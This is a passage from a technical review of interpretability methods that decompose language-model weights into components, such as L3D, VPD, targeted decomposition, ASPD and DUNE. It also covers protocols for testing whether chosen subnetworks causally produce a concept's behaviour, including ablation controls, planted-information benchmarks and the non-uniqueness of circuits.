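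### Directions that rebuild gradients

One answer is to compute a separate gradient for each example, as Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) do in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They pair each example with another chosen at random, hold the second example's output fixed as a reference, and take the gradient of the divergence between the two outputs. This gradient shows how a small change in each weight would move the first example's output towards the reference or away from it.

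Their method, L3D, then learns a limited number of directions in weight space that can rebuild these gradients. A matrix V_in converts each gradient ∇D into one number per direction. L3D keeps the largest tenth of these numbers across a batch of examples and sets the others to zero, a step written as Λ. A second matrix, V_out, converts the remaining numbers back into a gradient. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the reconstruction error

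‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

L3D uses the columns of V_out as its directions and stores them in a low-rank form to save memory. Chrisman and colleagues also considered using the average output as the reference, but averaging can remove correlations between outputs. They name a 2023 method by Matena and Raffel as a forerunner. That method finds the main directions in each example's Fisher information matrix, which is related to the squared gradients used in Fisher scores.

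| Model | Directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Toy: reproduces 5 inputs using 2 neurons | 5 | 19% |
| Toy: computes 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs using 5 neurons | 10 | 6.4% |
| Toy: squares 5 inputs | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of a small language model, TinyStories-8M | 100 | 40% |
| One block of an image classifier, MobileNet-v3-small | 100 | 23% |

In all three toy models, L3D found one direction for each input. The 19% error arises because five inputs share two neurons and interfere with each other when several are present. In the second model, each weight serves many inputs, so the correct directions overlap. L3D still recovered them well enough for Chrisman and colleagues to estimate the coefficients of the weighted sums, and the estimates had a squared correlation of 0.92 with the true values. The 32% error is probably due in part to the settings, which allow each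 example a tenth of the five directions, or only half a direction on average. In another toy model, with 30 inputs that occur in groups of five, L3D found one direction per group.

The results on real models are mostly qualitative. Chrisman and colleagues looked at the texts each direction affected most and found that most directions in TinyStories-8M had a recognisable role. One mainly affected the prediction after "Thank", and another mainly affected the prediction after "Once upon". However, a 40% error leaves much of the gradient unexplained, and 40% of the directions for the image classifier went unused.

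Because L3D relies on gradients, it would also miss the weight *a* in the four-weight network, whose gradient is zero. A direction has no natural size, so L3D doesn't determine how much of the current weights a researcher should subtract to remove it. In the toy models, moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the outputs for the matching input, but large steps also affected other outputs.

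Because the pairs are random, L3D groups examples without reference to any named concept. As a possible extension, Chrisman and colleagues suggest using hand-picked pairs that differ in one behaviour, which would turn L3D into a search for that behaviour.

### Components that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the problem of size by requiring the components to add up to the model's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. For each input, this method estimates how much every component contributes and trains the top few to reproduce the model's output. Each component is as large as the whole model, so the method is too computationally demanding for all but toy models. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses rank-one components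 and trains a second network to predict which ones are necessary for each input. It checks these predictions by weakening the other components by random amounts.

The 2026 method of Braun and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), checks them against the most damaging amounts it can find. VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c **u**_c**v**_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the components leave out. At each token position, the second network gives every component a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. VPD then runs the model with the component multiplied by a strength *m*, which can be anything from *g* to 1. A component with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength between 0 and 1, and the model's output should stay nearly the same whatever that strength is.

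Training minimises the change in output for two sets of strengths, one random and one adversarial. The adversarial set is found by gradient ascent, which searches for the strengths that change the output most. Other loss terms keep importances low, discourage components that matter on many inputs and keep Δ small.

Partial ablation exposes pairs of components that cancel, such as two that contribute +5 and −5 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but halving only the first lowers it by 2.5. VPD therefore passes its own test only if it gives both components a high importance.

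Testing partial strengths also rules out decompositions that only memorize the training data. Such a decomposition could have one component per training example, built to reproduce that example's output when every other component is off. It would work perfectly on the training data but reveal nothing about the model. When the adversary partly switches on the other components, the decomposition no longer reproduces the output. If a decomposition passes the test, its explanations can be combined. For example, if one set of components accounts for one prompt and another set accounts for a second prompt, keeping both sets should work for both prompts.

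### A decomposed language model

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They allowed for 38,912 components across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, but VPD used only 9,972. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important at each token position.

The table shows how well the components predict text when Δ is left out. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

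| Components | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only its important components, the model predicts only about as well as it did after 12% of its training. The losses look similar because most of a model's training goes into small improvements.

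The decomposition also withstands the adversary only up to a point. Braun and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions, which is zero when they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 adversary steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of the components labelled unimportant can therefore still change the output drastically. Braun and colleagues expect that better training would help, but they don't think complete robustness is a sensible goal, because an adversary can add up many small, accidental interactions between components that the model never uses together. It is still unclear how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

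They compared VPD with transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider one trained to imitate it using few active units. With the standard training method for each, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts. This lead disappeared when they trained and evaluated both on the same objectives, although VPD did better when the training and evaluation objectives differed. VPD's clearer advantage is that it used about the same number of components when allowed half, two or four times the usual number, whereas transcoders split their units into ever narrower ones when given more.

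VPD also works on attention layers, where a component can span several heads. In the second layer, a pair of components in the query and key matrices directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the query component reduced this attention in several heads, so a mask over whole heads could not have isolated the behaviour.

### Pronouns, brackets and emoticons

To find the components behind a single prediction, Braun and colleagues froze the decomposition and searched again for importances that preserved only that prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. For this prediction, the search returned 150 components with the adversary included and six without it.

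| Strength of the other components | "her" with 150 components | "her" with 6 components |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, apart from any remaining importance | 100% | 89.5% |
| Random | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Chosen by the adversary | 44.3% | less than 0.05% |

The six components form two understandable pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other responds to "lost" by making pronouns such as "her" more likely. The same components also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but with more confidence than the complete model does, because the search left out components that favour other words. The six are therefore enough to produce the answer, but they don't explain how likely the complete model makes it relative to the alternatives.

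For "The prince lost his crown", the search with the adversary returned 160 components, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess prompt. A search without the adversary returned six components, which predict "his" even when the prompt mentions a princess. This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and needs information about "princess" to change that prediction.

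The second case is the prompt "< u , v", after which the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. Two of the 158 components the search found, both in MLP layers, matter especially. Removing one from the complete model lowers the probability to 15.8%, removing the other lowers it to 24.3%, and removing both lowers it to 4.6%. Other closing symbols, such as ")", then become more likely than ">", so these two components seem to help determine which type of bracket to close, while other parts of the model detect that one is open.

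This case also shows how a simpler ablation can mislead. In the complete model, removing the second layer's attention output components at the position of "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 1.5%. But if a researcher removes them from the set of 158 and leaves the unimportant components off, the probability stays near 100%, because the remaining components can give the right answer with little information when the competing predictions are switched off. The probability falls to 2.1% only when the adversary chooses the strengths of the unimportant components.

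Braun and colleagues also used a component to edit the model by hand. They chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output direction **u** with the direction that promotes the token "o". The edited model completes emoticons as surprised faces. Compared with this edit, LoRA adapters trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects on nearby tokens but larger ones on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller ones on both. These results are more mixed than the plain-language *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, which describes the edit's side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning, though with a remaining gap. Braun and colleagues picked emoticons because the model has a few components devoted to them, so the result may not carry over to concepts whose components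 are less distinct.

### The objection to binary masks

The gap between six and 150 components is a reason to doubt masks over single weights. Braun and colleagues think learned binary masks are very unlikely to survive adversarial partial ablation. If the weights outside a mask don't matter to a behaviour, restoring each one to half its value should be as harmless as leaving them all out. Mask searches usually don't train for this, because they run the model with each weight either on or off.

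They offer this as a judgement and report no test of a binary weight mask. Their closest measurement is the result for "her", where the adversary reduced the probability from 89.5% to less than 0.05%. That result is for VPD components selected for one prompt, while a mask such as DiscoGP's selects single weights for a whole task. The cases are similar enough to make the objection plausible, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for a mask.

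A researcher could run this test on an existing mask. For an isolation mask, they would restore the deleted weights at strengths between 0 and 1 and check whether the behaviour persists. For a removal mask, they would only partly remove the selected weights and check whether other facts survive. Random strengths are probably too weak a test, since they raised the probability of "her". The researcher would need to search for the most damaging strengths, as VPD does.

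However, a failure would be hard to interpret. VPD's adversary controls about 10,000 components at each position, while a mask over GPT-2 small would give it about 85 million weights to vary. With that many weights, the adversary might break almost any behaviour by adding up tiny effects. Comparing several masks under the same number of steps would therefore be more informative than testing whether one mask passes.

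### Decomposing only what chosen data use

VPD explains everything a model does, which is more than someone studying one concept needs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the parts of a model that process a chosen set of texts. This method comes closer than the other methods for finding components to a search for a single concept's subnetwork, because the researcher specifies the target by choosing the texts.

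Running VPD on the target texts alone doesn't work. Suppose the target data for the 2 × 2 matrix contain only the input for fact A, (1, 1). These data determine what a component does along (1, 1) but leave its behaviour in other directions arbitrary. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (4, 0) also has rank one and gives the correct output, (4, 4), but subtracting it from the original matrix changes the output for fact B from (2, −2) to (−2, −6).

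Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams, the target texts and ordinary training text. The remainder Δ now holds everything that the target texts don't use. On target texts, the adversary can weaken Δ by any amount, so the components have to reproduce the output without relying on it. On ordinary text, Δ stays at full strength. The penalty on importance applies to both streams, which favours components that matter as little as possible on other text.

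They tested this on the four-layer model that Braun and colleagues had decomposed, using CSS code, which sets the appearance of web pages. The targeted decomposition took about 7% as much computation as the full one and returned 1,638 components instead of 9,972. It took less computation partly because it learned fewer components. In a toy model, the targeted version also needed about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

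A model made only of the 1,638 components had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. This means that, on average, the tokens predicted by the original model kept about 55% of their original probability on CSS and no more than 14% on the other languages. On English, the reduced model mostly predicted "the". The components are therefore clearly specialised and pass a rough isolation test.

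Removal is harder, because many of the 1,638 components also process other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for components that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another helps to predict units such as "px" after numbers. Removing such components one at a time made predictions worse on CSS but barely changed them on other languages. This is good evidence that individual components are specific to CSS, but it doesn't show that removing all of them would erase the model's ability to write CSS.

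Their second, much narrower target was two common lines of code that language models memorise, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embeddings, targeted decomposition found 248 components for these two phrases. Some were active on only one phrase and others on both, and some of the shared ones were also active on unrelated text, such as the beginning of every line. Removing the components specific to one phrase stopped the model from predicting that phrase's ending, with almost no change on other text. Removing components from a decomposition done without ordinary text had heavy side effects.

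They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. The model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Like the replaced answers in Cui and colleagues' edits, this is stronger evidence than removal. However, they tried the swap only on these pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easier target than knowledge a model can express in many ways.

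The components are also more repeatable than the weight masks Bayazit and colleagues learned. Two runs with different random seeds produced closely matching components for the two phrases, especially in their input directions. But the number of components depends on the target data. The joint decomposition of the four-layer model produced 77 components, while the same phrases use 1,708 components of the full decomposition. If two components always occur together in the target texts, the method can merge them into one. To separate two concepts, a researcher needs target texts in which they occur independently.

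Redundancy is also a problem, because if a model has two ways to produce an answer, the penalty on importance favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which was enough, and the decomposition missed much of the duplicate. To check for this in language models, they compared how much each component matters with and without Δ. They found preliminary signs of missing duplicates for CSS and none for the two memorised phrases. Removing a fact's components could therefore leave a working copy in the model.

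### Using activations to guide the split

VPD evaluates components using the model's final output, a signal that becomes more indirect in deeper models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces ASPD, which uses activations inside the model instead. ASPD learns a set of features that describe the activations, with only a few active at each token, and assigns one component to each feature. A component is used only when its feature is active, and ASPD trains the active components to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix.

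They applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components in total. They then examined the task of choosing "Mary" rather than "John", which Yu and colleagues had also used. Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, and ASPD found components within them that match the heads' known roles. In one head that helps the model avoid repeating "John", removing one component from the query matrix and one from the key matrix largely suppressed the expected attention pattern. Some components were less precise than the task requires. For example, one represents "a token after a name", but the computation depends on "a token after John".

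Cao and colleagues also compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. To measure interpretability, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five text examples, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also removed the components most closely linked to a feature and measured the share of the resulting change that fell on that feature. The table gives this share divided by the share from removing random components, so 1 is no better than chance.

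| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Odd one out, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Precision of removal, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Precision of removal, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet work well on larger models, though they come from researchers who were testing a rival method on single matrices. ASPD's advantage is also smaller than the ratios imply. On Qwen-3-8B, only 5.3% of the total change fell on the intended feature. ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the weights or to survive partial ablation. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements after finding that they had mixed or negative effects on their measures. ASPD's components are therefore easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think that the model builds its output from them.

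*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides the incoming weights of a single neuron among the concepts it responds to. The method collects the inputs that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each incoming connection contributes on each input. It then clusters inputs with similar contributions and treats each cluster as one concept. If a connection matters much more for one cluster, its weight goes to that concept. The weight of every other connection is split equally among the concepts. Suppose a neuron has the weights (2, 3, 1) and responds to dogs through the first connection, to violins through the second and to both through the third. DUNE would divide these weights into (2, 0, 0.5) for dogs and (0, 3, 0.5) for violins.

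The parts always add up to the original weights, so the model's output doesn't change. In the main tests, on the image model DINOv2, DUNE raised the similarity among the images that most strongly activate each unit from 36% to 65%. The best competing method reached 57% and lowered the model's accuracy by about 1.4 points.

However, DUNE can't separate concepts that use the same connections with different signs. In the first row of the 2 × 2 matrix, fact A produces contributions of (3, 1) and fact B produces (3, −1). DUNE would recognise two clusters, but both concepts would get the same weights, (1.5, 0.5), because it compares only the sizes of the contributions when it assigns connections. Components with their own input directions don't have this limitation.

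### From components to a named concept

Scale is the most obvious limit of decomposition. The largest model that Braun and colleagues decomposed has 67 million weights, and the targeted version has been shown to work on one about the size of GPT-2 small. Training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the model several times to find damaging strengths and also uses the second network to predict importance. The targeted version saves the most compute when the concept is narrow.

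A deeper problem is that the components' weights add up, but their effects may not. In the four-weight network, for example, deleting *b* and *c* together does more harm than the two separate deletions combined. Braun and colleagues' graphs show how strongly components influence one another on a given prompt, but they don't yet describe how components combine when they pass through a neuron's nonlinear function, so they don't fully specify the computation.

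Each rank-one component also belongs to a single matrix, while a concept's behaviour usually involves several matrices. Braun and colleagues group components that tend to be important at the same token position. This grouping misses pairs that work together at different positions, such as a query component at one token and a key component at an earlier one.

Even well-chosen components don't come with labels, so researchers label them by looking at the texts on which they are active. These labels don't always match a single concept. One component in the pathway for "her" is active on female names but also in scientific writing. Conversely, at least six components in one MLP matrix are specific to emoticons.

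A per-concept loss could link components to concepts. If G is the gradient of a concept's loss for one weight matrix, removing a component **uv**ᵀ changes that loss by about −**u**ᵀG**v**. This is the same first-order score as before, summed over all the weights the component touches. For the four-layer model, scoring every component for each of Zheng and Shani's 9,061 concepts would produce 90 million numbers, which would take up 181 megabytes, compared with about 500 gigabytes for scores of its single weights. Braun and colleagues suggest a similar projection to learn what each training step teaches a model, but leave it to future work. Like other first-order estimates, these scores could be badly wrong about the effect of fully deleting a component, so they would serve mainly to shortlist components for ablation.

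## Testing whether the chosen weights cause the concept's behaviour

Gradient scores, learned masks and decompositions all produce candidate subnetworks, but being selected by one of these methods is weak evidence that the weights cause the concept's behaviour. A mask trained to raise the loss on 14 facts will nearly always raise it on those 14 facts. A causal test has to measure effects that the search did not optimise for, on examples that the search did not use.

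### The protocol

1. Before the search, set aside some examples of the concept and some other ways of wording them, and decide what result will count as failure.
2. Run the removal test on the held-out examples.
3. Run the isolation test on the same examples.
4. Repeat both tests with matched random controls.
5. Measure how removal affects related concepts, unrelated concepts and ordinary text.
6. Repeat the search and all the tests with new random seeds and new examples.

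Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five language models for circuits, which are sets of connected model parts behind a task. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks to find the circuits and another 200 to test them. A researcher who also has to choose a cutoff or density needs a third set of examples, because picking the best setting on the test examples inflates the result. Testing on new wordings is a separate check from testing on new examples, and the masks that Bayazit and colleagues learned for GPT-2 had a much smaller relative effect on wordings the search had not used.

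The related concepts in step 5 help identify what the subnetwork does. Suppose a researcher removes the candidate weights for "Dublin is the capital of Ireland". If the model also can no longer name the capitals of other countries, the weights are probably used for the relation "capital of". If it loses other facts about Ireland, they are probably used for facts about Ireland in general.

### Necessity and general damage

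Removing any large set of weights does some harm, so the drop in accuracy has to be compared with the drop from a control. Li and Subramani define

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after subnetwork removal) / original accuracy

A value near 0 means that the circuit matters no more than the control, and a negative value means that it matters less. The control is drawn at random from outside the circuit and has the same number of parts of each type. Matching the types matters because MLP layers make up only about 4% of the parts that Li and Subramani counted in Llama-3.2-3B, but up to 41% of a circuit. A control drawn without regard to type would be almost all attention heads, which are much smaller than MLP layers.

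In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80% of four-option questions about volcanoes and 80% of those about Roman history. A search returns a "volcano" subnetwork that contains 5% of the weights, mostly in the first MLP layer.

| Removed weights | Volcano questions | Roman history questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Volcano subnetwork | 30% | 36% |
| Random weights from the whole model | 78% | 78% |
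| Random weights from the same matrices | 40% | 41% |

Most of the drop from 80% to 30% is general damage, and at most a small part is specific to volcanoes. Necessity is (78 − 30)/80 = 0.60 when the control is random weights from the whole model, but only (40 − 30)/80 = 0.125 when the control weights come from the same matrices as the subnetwork. Removing any similar set of weights from those matrices would lose 40 of the 50 points. Removing the subnetwork also lowers the score on Roman history questions by 44 points, which is further evidence of general damage.

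Even that small part is uncertain, because with 200 questions the 10-point difference between the subnetwork and the matched control has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points if the two results are independent. The formula also cannot reach 1 on tasks where guessing gets some answers right. Guessing gets 25% here, so a perfect result, with a control that leaves accuracy at 80%, would score (80 − 25)/80 = 0.69.

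In Li and Subramani's experiments, necessity was clearly positive for most tasks but low for a Boolean logic task, even though the circuits for different examples contained much the same attention heads and MLP layers. A component can therefore appear consistently across circuits without being necessary for the task.

One random control isn't enough, because removing it may do unusually little or unusually great damage. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) treats the comparison as a statistical test. It defines "partial necessity" as removing the circuit doing more damage than removing a random one in at least a chosen share of draws. If removing the circuit does more damage than removing any of *n* random controls, a researcher can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the true share is *q* or lower, provided *q*ⁿ is below 0.05. That takes 29 controls for a share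 of 90% and 299 for a share of 99%. The study also applied stricter tests to six circuits, and four passed the test for containing no superfluous parts.

The random control can also be too easy to beat, because the selected weights may be larger than average and removing large weights tends to do more harm. A stricter control uses random weights of similar size from the same matrices. If a mask fills most of a matrix, too few other weights may remain for a matched control, and comparison with other concepts is then the better check. Li and Subramani summarise that comparison as a "specificity gap", the damage from a task's own circuit minus the average damage from other tasks' circuits.

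### Zeros, averages, partial removal and scaling

A weight *w* with input *x* contributes *wx* to an output. Setting the weight to zero removes this contribution. A researcher can instead replace the contribution with its average by also adding the constant *w* times the average of *x* to the output. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and *x* averages 4, always staying between 3.9 and 4.1. Zeroing lowers the output by about 2, while averaging changes it by at most 0.05. If only zeroing harms the behaviour, the behaviour depends on the average contribution but may not depend on how the contribution varies with the model's input.

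The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers and selected the 12 neurons whose removal mattered most. Setting them to zero at the last token reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activities with their averages, or with their activities on a different capital question, had almost no effect. The activities typically varied by only 0.12 around a level of about 2.5, so there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

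A random control would not have revealed this, since the neurons do matter. Inserting the same neurons' activities from another question was more informative. For a concept such as "volcano", a researcher could insert activities from sentences that have the same form but are about something else. But in Li and Subramani's study, the conclusions were the same with zeros and averages, so the choice of replacement values doesn't always matter.

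Partial removal gives each weight its own strength between 0 and 1, and adversarial partial ablation searches for the most damaging strengths. Scaling multiplies the whole subnetwork by one factor to show how the behaviour depends on the subnetwork's strength. In the four-weight network, halving *a* leaves the probability of "Prize" at 88% because the neuron stays at its ceiling, so a researcher who tried only a factor of one half would wrongly conclude that *a* doesn't matter. Reducing *a* to a quarter lowers the probability to 73%, and removing it lowers the probability to 50%. Halving *b* and *c* together lowers it to 73%.

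| Intervention | What a change in behaviour shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting weights to zero | The model needs something the weights supply, possibly only a constant | The model may leave its normal range |
| Replacing outputs with averages | The model needs the part of the output that varies | The average may be a value that never occurs, such as 2 for a neuron whose activity is always 0 or 4 |
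| Partial removal | The behaviour depends on the weights at intermediate strengths or in particular combinations | There are too many combinations to try them all |
| Scaling | The behaviour depends on the subnetwork's overall strength | It can't separate the weights inside the subnetwork, and factors above 1 may be unnatural |

### When removal gives the wrong impression

Removing a subnetwork understates its role if the rest of the model can replace it. Another part may already perform the same function, or it may change its activity in response to the removal, as backup attention heads do. Yavuz cites a related finding, the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for a removed one.

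To tell a copy from compensation, a researcher can record the activities of the remaining parts with and without the subnetwork. If the behaviour survives and the other parts hardly change, a copy is the more likely explanation. If some of them change in a way that restores the answer, they are compensating. The researcher can also hold all later parts at their original activities so that they can't react. Suppose a subnetwork adds 3 directly to the right answer's logit, and a backup restores 2 when the subnetwork is removed. Ordinary removal lowers the logit by 1, while removal with the later parts held fixed lowers it by 3. Holding the later parts fixed measures only the subnetwork's direct contribution to the output, because its effects through those parts stay in place.

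Copies are harder to find because when one is removed, the other can still produce the behaviour. The researcher has to remove both together, for example by searching again in a model that already lacks the first subnetwork. If the second search finds weights that matter only when the first set is missing, the model probably has a copy. Removing more weights also does more general damage, so the random control has to remove the same number of weights in total.

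Removing weights overstates their role when it puts the rest of the model in a state that never normally occurs. Most transformers rescale each activation before a layer uses it, typically by dividing by the root mean square of its numbers. The root mean square of the activation (10, 1) is 7.1, so the second number becomes 0.14. If an experimenter removes the weights that supply the constant 10, the activation becomes (0, 1), its root mean square is 0.71 and the second number becomes 1.41. Every later layer then receives a signal ten times as strong as before, although the weights that produced it haven't changed. The model's answer may therefore change even if the removed weights supplied no information about the concept.

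Replacing outputs with averages avoids this problem because the 10 stays in place. Another check is to compare the size of the activations after removal with their usual range. If they fall far outside it, a milder intervention, such as scaling by 0.9, at least shows whether the behaviour starts to change while the model is still close to normal.

### When isolation fails for weights that matter

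In the four-weight network, removing *b* and *c* together destroys the behaviour, but keeping only *b* and *c* also gives a probability of 50%, because they have nothing to pass on unless *a* activates the neuron. More generally, according to Chang and Bergen, a circuit that performs one step of a behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for it, whereas if several circuits can each perform the whole behaviour, any one of them is enough and none is necessary.

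Isolation by zeroing is also a harsh test, because keeping only 1.4% of a model's weights removes those that process grammar and keep activations in their normal range, along with the rest of the other 98.6%. Chang and Bergen propose starting from a small subnetwork whose behaviour researchers already understand, and they intend their subnetworks for bigram prediction to serve as this base. A researcher would add a concept's subnetwork to the bigram subnetwork and check whether the concept's behaviour appears. Chang and Bergen leave such experiments to future work.

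It is also hard to decide what to switch off when testing sufficiency. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how models make verbs agree with their subjects, and tests sufficiency by changing the activations of the proposed parts. It avoids ablating everything else because the rest of the circuit is hard to define, especially for a single part. With a mask over weights, the remaining weights are easy to list, but a researcher still has to decide whether to delete embeddings, normalisation weights and layers that the search never covered. Chang and Bergen's masks, for example, leave the embeddings and normalisation weights in place, so a sufficiency test can only show that the chosen weights are enough in combination with these.

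A random control is less useful here than in the removal test. Almost any random 1% of a model's weights produces nonsense on its own, so doing better than a random subset shows little. The better control is again to run the same search at the same density on an untrained model.

Chang and Bergen also searched for bigram subnetworks at many stages of Pythia-1B's training, including before the first step. The masks for the untrained model fitted bigram predictions less well than those for the trained one, which is evidence that training contributed to the behaviour. In both cases, the first MLP layer held the largest share of the selected weights, so their location isn't evidence of the same thing, because the search favours that layer even without training.

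### Planting information in known weights

All these tests evaluate a subnetwork by the model's behaviour, because nobody knows where a trained model stores a concept. Comparing the subnetwork with one found by another search method would only show whether the two methods agree. Planting information in weights chosen in advance provides a known location, independent of any search method, to check the results against.

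Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five search methods on 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the model's neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured how many of these neurons each method could recover. When they had used 0.1% of neurons, the best method, a learned mask called Hard Concrete, ranked more than 80% of these neurons in its top 0.5% in three of four models, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

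Chang and colleagues ran removal tests for sentences that models had memorised during their original training, because the true location of these sentences was unknown. The table shows how the share of correctly reproduced tokens changed after they removed 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

| How the neurons were chosen | Target text | Other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | −57.7 points | −14.7 points |
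| Slimming (learned mask) | −48.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Highest activity | −26.8 points | −8.1 points |
| At random | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |

Learned masks erase the most, but integrated gradients are more selective. Removing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients did 6.6 times as much damage to the target as to other texts, compared with 3.9 times for Hard Concrete, a learned mask. Removing the neurons for one postal address often damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The removal test can't show whether the method fails to separate related texts or the model stores them in shared neurons.

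Chang and colleagues also tested a method that removes each neuron separately and ranks neurons by the result. It was less effective than the learned masks, which suggests that removing neurons one at a time doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together. In GPT-2 XL, removing a few neurons from each of 47 layers erased more of the target than removing the same total number from one layer. The only exception was the first layer, where removal also badly damaged other texts. A test confined to one layer can therefore miss most of a distributed subnetwork's effect.

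Their benchmark is artificial in two ways. It stores each sentence in whole neurons, and the model trains on nothing else while it learns the sentence. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information in individual weights during a longer period of ordinary training. They used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. Training on a group's details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the maskable weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The aim was then to make the model forget three groups and remember the other three.

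Boglioni and colleagues measured how well the weights that a forgetting method changes match the planted weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more signs of change than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a method given the locations of the planted weights scored 0.915. Yet the two methods were almost equally good at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

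A model can therefore stop showing a piece of knowledge even though the weights that store it changed hardly more than any others. Further training on other people's details restored some of the email addresses, and it restored the fewest after the method that had access to the planted locations. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well, so the benefit of knowing the location depended on the kind of information.

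The score of 0.515 doesn't show that all searches for weights fail. One of the three methods doesn't try to find where information is stored, and the other two look for whole layers or modules. Testing the per-weight scores and learned masks described above would be an obvious next step, since Boglioni and colleagues did not include them. Success on planted information would still leave some doubt, because the experimenters chose where to put it. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that information a model learns normally may not be confined to a small set of weights.

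### Several subnetworks can pass

A subnetwork that passes every test may still be one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this is common in networks small enough to check every possibility. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of it compute this perfectly in isolation, and a single part can often be described by several incompatible sequences of logical steps. Uniqueness matters for a claim about where the model stores a concept, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model.

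Yavuz found the same in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question had two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. The model then preferred the first step's answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Changing random neurons never had this effect.

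Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 preselected neurons. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, but Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The experiment doesn't show how many alternatives exist outside the preselected neurons. Inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also considerably weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is general disruption.

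The search method can influence the result more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two gradient-based methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56. For circuits of single neurons, the same-task index between the two methods was 0.16. A claim about location therefore needs a second search method as well as a repeat search with a new seed.

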